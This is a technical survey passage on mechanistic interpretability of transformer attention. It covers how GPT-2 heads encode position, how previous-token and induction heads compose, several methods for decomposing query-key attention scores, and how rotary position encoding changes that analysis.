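The account of previous-token heads depends on early heads attending roughly evenly to earlier tokens and thereby writing position information for later heads. Adler and colleagues provide evidence on both parts of this claim. For each head, they measured how much of the variation in its outputs for a given token type depends on the query's position. Position accounts for 90 to 99% of this variation in five heads (L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7). The analysis covers only about the first 190 positions.

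Some early heads write position, but only one of them, L1H10, does so by spreading its attention widely. L1H2 attends mostly to the token just before the query. The other three, L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7, are the heads whose attention to the special start token varies with the query's position.

These three heads give the start token different amounts of attention at different positions, which changes how much of its value vector they write. The vector itself is the same for every query, so position affects only the size of the start token's contribution to the output. If a head gives the start token 90% of its attention at position 10 and 60% at position 190, that contribution shrinks by a third, and a later head can estimate the position from its size. Attention to the start token falls as the text goes on in L1H3 and L1H8, and rises in L2H7. It explains between 23% and 41% of the variation in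 each head's output. Much of the remaining variation comes from attention to nearby tokens, which also changes with position.

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) found evidence that later heads use a signal of this kind. To write an acronym, GPT-2 has to copy the first letters of several words in the right order. The heads that copy the letters seem to get each word's position partly from how much it attends to the start token. Swapping these attention values between words reduced performance, especially for the first letter.

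Adler and colleagues found that the five heads mostly add a signal in different directions rather than strengthening the original position embeddings, which are still in the residual stream. Ten directions contain 99.8% of the variation in the original embeddings, but only between 0.2% and 19% of the variation in what these heads write. The new signal is about as large as the original embeddings or larger.

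This seems at odds with the repeated-token result, where the main position directions at layer 2 are close to the original ones. However, Song and Zhong found that residual stream vectors become about eleven times longer from the input of layer 0 to the input of layer 1. If the position signal grows with them, a new signal as large as the original embeddings would be small by comparison.

To find out whether the model uses the new signal, Adler and colleagues removed it from the five heads' outputs and left the original embeddings in place:

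| Removal | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| The new position signal, from the five heads | 0.0117 |
| The same directions, from other heads in layer 1 | 0.0003 |
| Random directions | 0.0011 |

The effect is specific but small, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct token by about 1.2%. Attention changed most in layer 2, and the changes shrank in deeper layers. Loss rose most, by 0.028, for tokens inside numbers and fell slightly for tokens that continue a word.

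Given the last result, the new signal is probably not the main source of position information for previous-token heads. Continuing a word depends heavily on the previous token, so damage to these heads should have raised the loss on word continuations, although other heads could have compensated. The new signal seems more useful for tracking progress through a sequence.

Adler and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that separate directions let later heads read position without picking up token content. The original position embeddings are already nearly orthogonal to the token embeddings, so it is unclear how much a head would gain. Adler and colleagues found no similar group of heads in Gemma 2, whose rotary encoding keeps absolute position out of the value vectors.

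### Is the previous token position or content?

A previous-token head uses position to choose where to look, but much of what it copies is the identity of a token. Adler and colleagues' prediction from token averages closely reproduces the average output of four such heads: L0H7, L1H0, L2H3 and L2H5. Averaged over many texts, the output at a token reflects which tokens usually come before it. (They describe these heads as always attending one position back, but on repeated sequences of random tokens the previous position got only 18 to 33% of their attention.)

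Once a head has copied the previous token's identity, neither definition counts it as position. The residual stream at " Quist" now also contains the information that the previous token was " Mara". An induction head at the second " Mara" can match its own token with this information, and Song and Zhong's plots correctly show the match as content-to-content. But the match is possible only because an earlier head used position to find " Mara". In layer 0, shuffling a text's tokens doesn't change the content-to-content score between any two given tokens, except through the LayerNorm scales. In later layers, shuffling can change these scores because the content vectors contain information about order.

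Conversely, information about a position can count as content. *Induction heads—illustrated* describes a different way to perform induction, in which a head at the second " Mara" attends to the first " Mara" and copies its position. A later head then attends to the position right after the first " Mara". The walkthrough calls this pointer arithmetic and notes that such circuits seem to form less easily.

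The copied position would differ between texts, since the first " Mara" can be anywhere. Song and Zhong's averaging would therefore count it as content, and the later head's attention to " Quist" would appear as content-to-position. Their plots show content-to-content instead, which is evidence that the heads they examined match tokens. Because a copied position counts as content, a large content-to-position term in a later layer could come from comparing two positions. In layer 0, such a comparison can only appear in the position-to-position term.

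## What replaces the two-part split when finer parts are needed?

In later layers, the content-to-content term covers both a duplicate-token head, which matches the query's token with the key's own token, and an induction head, which matches it with the token before the key. To tell these apart, we have to split the residual stream into more than two parts.

The multiplication works for any split. Suppose the vector at each position is a sum of parts, $x_i = \sum_a c_{a,i}$. With the same folded matrices as before, the score before division by 8 is, apart from the amount that cancels in the softmax,

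$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b \frac{c_{a,i}\, W_{QK}\, c_{b,j}^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \sum_b \frac{b_Q W_K^\top c_{b,j}^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is still the scale of the whole vector. In layer 0, the parts are the two embeddings, and the formula gives the original six terms. The sum is exact even if the parts are meaningless, so exactness is not evidence that a split is good.

### What each component wrote

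The residual stream is the sum of the two embeddings and the outputs of all earlier heads and feed-forward steps. The attention score for each pair of positions can therefore be split into a table, with a row for each component's output at the query position and a column for each component's output at the key position. Before layer 5, 67 components have added to the stream (not counting constant biases), so the table has 4,489 cells.

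The two-head induction circuit needs only four of them. In the earlier example, which began " Mara Quist opened", suppose that the second " Mara" comes after " when". A previous-token head has copied " Mara" to " Quist" and " when" to the second " Mara". With invented numbers, already divided by 8, the induction head's table for the score from the second " Mara" to " Quist" might be:

| Written at the query, " Mara" | Key: embedding of " Quist" | Key: previous-token head's output (" Mara") |
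|---|---|---|
| Embedding of " Mara" | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| Previous-token head's output (" when") | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The large cell pairs the current token's embedding with the previous-token head's output, and the four cells for " Quist" add up to 6.4. If the cells for " opened" add up to 0.4, " Quist" gets $e^6$, or about 400, times as much attention as " opened". In a duplicate-token head, the large cell would pair the current token's embedding with the key token's embedding, and it would appear when the key is the first " Mara".

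Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because an earlier head's output becomes part of a later head's key. They tested this in a two-layer model by multiplying out the matrices behind the large cell, which gives a table of scores for every pair of tokens. If matching tokens tend to score higher, the table should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads' tables did. Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of matching but don't prove it, since a table can have them and still give some tokens a low score with themselves.

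*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) splits GPT-2's attention scores on prompts in which one of two names appears twice. It ranks the heads after layer 0 by how much each one supplied to the keys of four induction heads. Previous-token heads appeared in the ranking in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3.

A large contribution doesn't always matter to the task. Chen and colleagues found that layer 0 components contribute a lot on every prompt, whether or not a name repeats, much like a bias. To measure how much a component affects a head's attention pattern, they use the standard deviation of its contribution across keys, because only differences between keys affect the softmax. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, such scores accurately predicted the damage from cutting a component's connections, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within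 layers.

Reading only the largest cell can also leave out much of the circuit. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the simple two-head account in a small model and found it explained only 35% of the loss. A more general account explained 89%, because the induction heads also used information that reached them by other paths.

### Pairs of learned features

The large cell in the example shows which component supplied the matching information, but not which property of " Mara" the head matched. It could be the exact token, or just the fact that it is a first name. Learned features offer parts that people can label. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector at each position as

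$$x_i = \sum_f z_{f,i}\, d_f + b + r_i$$

where $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $z_{f,i}$ is its activation (zero for most features), $b$ is a constant and $r_i$ is the error. Kamath and colleagues substitute this into both sides of the score and sort the resulting terms by size. They call the result query-key attributions. The term for feature $f$ at the query and feature $g$ at the key is

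$$\frac{z_{f,i}\, z_{g,j}\; d_f W_{QK}\, d_g^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the same expansion without the error terms. If the scales are fixed, every term that contains the key's constant $b$ is the same for all keys and cancels, just as the key bias does. The key's features and error each pair with the query's features, constant and error, giving six groups of terms again.

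In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" combine two heuristics, attending to any name and specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

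When the prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" instead of "Aunt Sally" and ends in "Aunt Mary", two kinds of feature pair contribute separately to the score for "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the query interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at the key, which is ordinary induction. Features for names of aunts and uncles also interact with each other. The cross terms, such as the one between the "Mary" and "name of an aunt" features, are weak. The query's constant also contributes by favouring names in general, much as the bias-to-content term favours rare tokens in GPT-2's first layer.

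These labels leave out position. For induction to work, the first "Sally" must already have attended to "Aunt", and the attributions explain this with a first-name feature at the query and a title feature at the key. But if a text mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, and the feature pairs don't explain how it would. Kamath and colleagues left this question to future work.

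Later work found keys whose features have little to do with their tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because a feature at the query for the vowel sound matches a feature at the key for a line break after that sound. Another head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied features for Zambia to the "a", and the later head attends more strongly between places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to the "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

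### Contrasting matched and unmatched keys

A sparse autoencoder learns features that reconstruct the residual stream, but these may not be the features a particular head uses. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead choose a property first, then look for it directly in the head's queries and keys.

For each query $q$, they take a key $k^+$ that matches it in the chosen property and a key $k^-$ that doesn't. Everything else about the two keys should be the same. They then average the products of query and key coordinates over many examples and subtract:

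$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q^\top k^+] - \mathbb{E}[q^\top k^-]$$

To see what this isolates, write the query as $q_1 + q_2$ and the keys as $k_1^{\pm} + k_2$, where the parts numbered 1 carry the chosen property. The part $k_2$ is the same in both keys, so it cancels:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q_1^\top (k_1^+ - k_1^-)] + \mathbb{E}[q_2^\top (k_1^+ - k_1^-)]$$

If the other properties vary independently of the chosen one and all parts average zero, the second expectation is zero, leaving only the interaction of the chosen property with itself.

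A singular value decomposition writes $\Delta C$ as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. The number of pieces needed to capture 99% of the squared size of $\Delta C$ estimates how many dimensions the property occupies. The pieces also give the property's directions among the queries and keys.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a task with known answers. They trained a single attention head to find one of 16 items using two hidden properties and report the item's label. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each property when the head had enough dimensions for both. When it had too few, the head compressed the properties into overlapping directions, and the method's estimates were wrong.

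They also swapped the recovered parts of two keys. Swapping both properties moved all the attention from the original item to the other one, while swapping random directions had much less effect.

The language-model tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. In one test, a prompt listed items such as fruits, animals and vehicles and then asked for a category. Each of five categories took up a single dimension in the heads that pick out the right items. Swapping these five dimensions between a fruit and an animal moved attention from one to the other, but not all of it, so the heads must also use something else.

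In the other test, a prompt put nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. The heads used two or three dimensions for the jam's place in the list and nine or ten for its identity. The split into position and content handles this example badly because being second in a list is a kind of position, but Song and Zhong's averages over texts would mostly count it as content. The second item in a list can appear anywhere in a text.

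Lee and colleagues explain a score by dividing the query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. The dot products of these parts with a key add up exactly to that key's score. But if the order and identity directions overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever one the researcher removes first.

### Two earlier attempts on GPT-2

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained features to reproduce attention patterns rather than the residual stream. They reasoned that many differences between scores have no effect. For example, if a key gets almost no attention, it hardly matters whether its score is very low or extremely low.

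They trained one dictionary of 2,400 features for queries and another for keys, in layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2. They then trained a mask to remove as many feature pairs as possible while preserving the attention patterns. Each layer has about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head, and the mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 of them, depending on the layer.

The result looks sparser than it is because 80 to 95% of the features never became active. Among the active features, the mask removed 80 to 90% of the pairs. GPT-2 kept almost all of its performance when run with the reconstructed patterns, though removing the true patterns does less damage than removing many other parts of the model.

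One query feature that is active on a large share of tokens raises attention to the start token in several heads. This suggests that attention sinks don't depend only on the query bias, which fits the finding that almost half of GPT-2's sink remains without that bias.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, needed no training. They appended a 1 to every input vector, so that the query-key matrix could include the biases. A singular value decomposition then splits this larger matrix into 64 pieces:

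$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \sigma_n\, (\tilde x_i \cdot u_n)(v_n \cdot \tilde x_j)$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the extended input after LayerNorm, and $\sigma_n$ is the size of piece $n$, not a LayerNorm scale. Franco and Crovella treated the largest group of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise and set it aside. They tested this on 256 prompts from the two-names task and the openings of 256 general texts. When a head put more than half its attention on one token, usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three.

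The number of terms each head uses fits what it does. L4H11, the strongest previous-token head, mainly used one term, while the duplicate-token head L3H0 used many, as expected if it compares whole tokens. Removing small signals found this way usually made GPT-2 worse at choosing the right name, and amplifying them usually made it better.

The rule for noise uses the raw score, but some of that score, including everything from the key bias, is the same for all keys. A piece can therefore count as signal without affecting attention. Selecting pieces by differences in score between keys would be safer.

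### What each method leaves unexplained

| Method | Parts | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Component table | outputs of heads and feed-forward steps | what each output means |
| Query-key attributions | learned features, a constant and an error | the error terms, and why other keys scored lower |
| Contrastive covariances | properties chosen in advance | everything the researcher didn't choose |
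| Bilinear dictionary | features trained on attention patterns | small errors in the patterns, and many features with no clear meaning |
| Singular vectors | 64 directions from the weights | what most of the directions mean |

Component tables and singular vectors account for the whole score, but their parts often can't be labelled. Methods with labelled parts leave some of the score unexplained, and this remainder can hide the most interesting step. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues could see that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but error terms obscured how the model had computed which answer was correct.

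A complete list of feature pairs may also be too long to summarise. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) derives simple rules from such pairs in GPT-2 but notes that attention can depend on the balance of many positive and negative interactions, which a rule based on one pair misses.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to impose a simpler form, in which each query feature interacts only with its own paired key feature. They struggled to reproduce the attention patterns with one-dimensional features. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the features' effect, however many they trained.

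A clear explanation of individual examples can fail as a general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested each year in the same sentence, strong attention stopped at 1986.

### Rotary encoding

All these methods assume that whatever affects the score is in the vectors the head reads. This holds for GPT-2, which adds position vectors to its input. Many newer models, including Llama and Mistral, add no position vector. They use rotary position encoding, in which each head rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

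A head with 64 dimensions divides each query and key into 32 pairs of coordinates. At position $i$, it turns each pair by $i$ times a fixed angle, which is large for some pairs and tiny for others. Write $R_i$ for all these rotations together. Turning forward by $i$ steps and back by $j$ steps is the same as turning by $i-j$ steps, so $R_i R_j^\top = R_{i-j}$. Leaving out biases, the score before scaling is

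$$(q_i R_i) \cdot (k_j R_j) = q_i R_i R_j^\top k_j^\top = u_i \left[ W_Q R_{i-j} W_K^\top \right] u_j^\top$$

where $u_i$ is again the normalised input at position $i$. The bracket is the query-key matrix, and it now depends on distance. The sum on either side of it contains no position embedding, so multiplying it out gives no separate position-to-position term. *Geometry without Position?* (2026), which compares the two designs for image models, makes the same contrast between adding a position vector and multiplying an interaction.

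For a single pair of coordinates that turns by $\theta$ per position, with query $(a, b)$, key $(c, d)$ and distance $n = i-j$, the score is

$$(ac + bd)\cos n\theta + (ad - bc)\sin n\theta$$

*Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) writes the whole score as a sum of terms, each combining a cosine and a sine. The contents of the query and key set the two coefficients, and distance sets the cosine and sine. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) concludes that queries and keys both mix information about what a token is with information about where it is.

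For example, let the query be $(1,0)$ and the angle 30 degrees. Suppose the key for " copper" is $(2,0)$ and the key for " sodium" is $(0,2)$. One token back, " copper" scores 1.73 and " sodium" scores 1. Two tokens back, the scores are reversed. A single layer 0 head in GPT-2 can't reverse the ranking of two tokens this way, apart from small effects of the LayerNorm scales.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, recovers a kind of two-part split by separating the matrix at distance zero from the change that rotation makes:

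$$W_Q R_n W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top + W_Q (R_n - I) W_K^\top$$

The first part doesn't depend on distance. Bento divides the squared size of the second part by the squared size of the first, then averages this ratio over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The average is low for heads that rely on pairs of coordinates that turn slowly.

In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between this value and the score on an induction test was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were in the lowest 7 to 30% of heads by this value, depending on the model. This agrees with Song and Zhong's finding that induction heads in GPT-2 match content. But the measure shows how strongly position could affect a head, not how strongly it does on real text. Using distance zero as the reference is also a convention, and another distance would give a different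 "content" part.

### What carries over from GPT-2

Adding a constant to all of a query's scores still doesn't change the softmax output, so the rules for reading along a row still apply. But if the model adds the key bias before the rotation, the bias no longer cancels, because its contribution to the score, $q_i R_{i-j} b_K^\top$, varies with the key's distance from the query. A key bias can therefore make a rotary head favour certain distances, which it can't do in GPT-2.

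The positional kernel applies only in part, because it requires each score to be the sum of a position term and a content term. With rotation, distance changes how each key's content affects the score, so the score generally doesn't split this way.

A rotary head can still have a purely positional part if its input vectors have a nonzero mean $m$. The term $m\, W_Q R_{i-j} W_K^\top m^\top$ depends only on distance, so it acts as a position-to-position term without any position embedding. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a pair of components that is nearly always active makes several heads attend to recent tokens in much the same way.

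The same query component also interacts with a key component that is active on about 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. In several heads, this interaction is stronger at longer distances, so it helps them attend to earlier boundaries in the text. This single term depends on both the key's content and its distance from the query.

Tables of components or features therefore still work in rotary models, but each distance needs its own table. A content-to-content table the size of GPT-2's would have 2.5 billion entries per head at every distance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* avoids this by computing a curve over distance for each pair of components, which is practical because a few pairs stand out from the rest.
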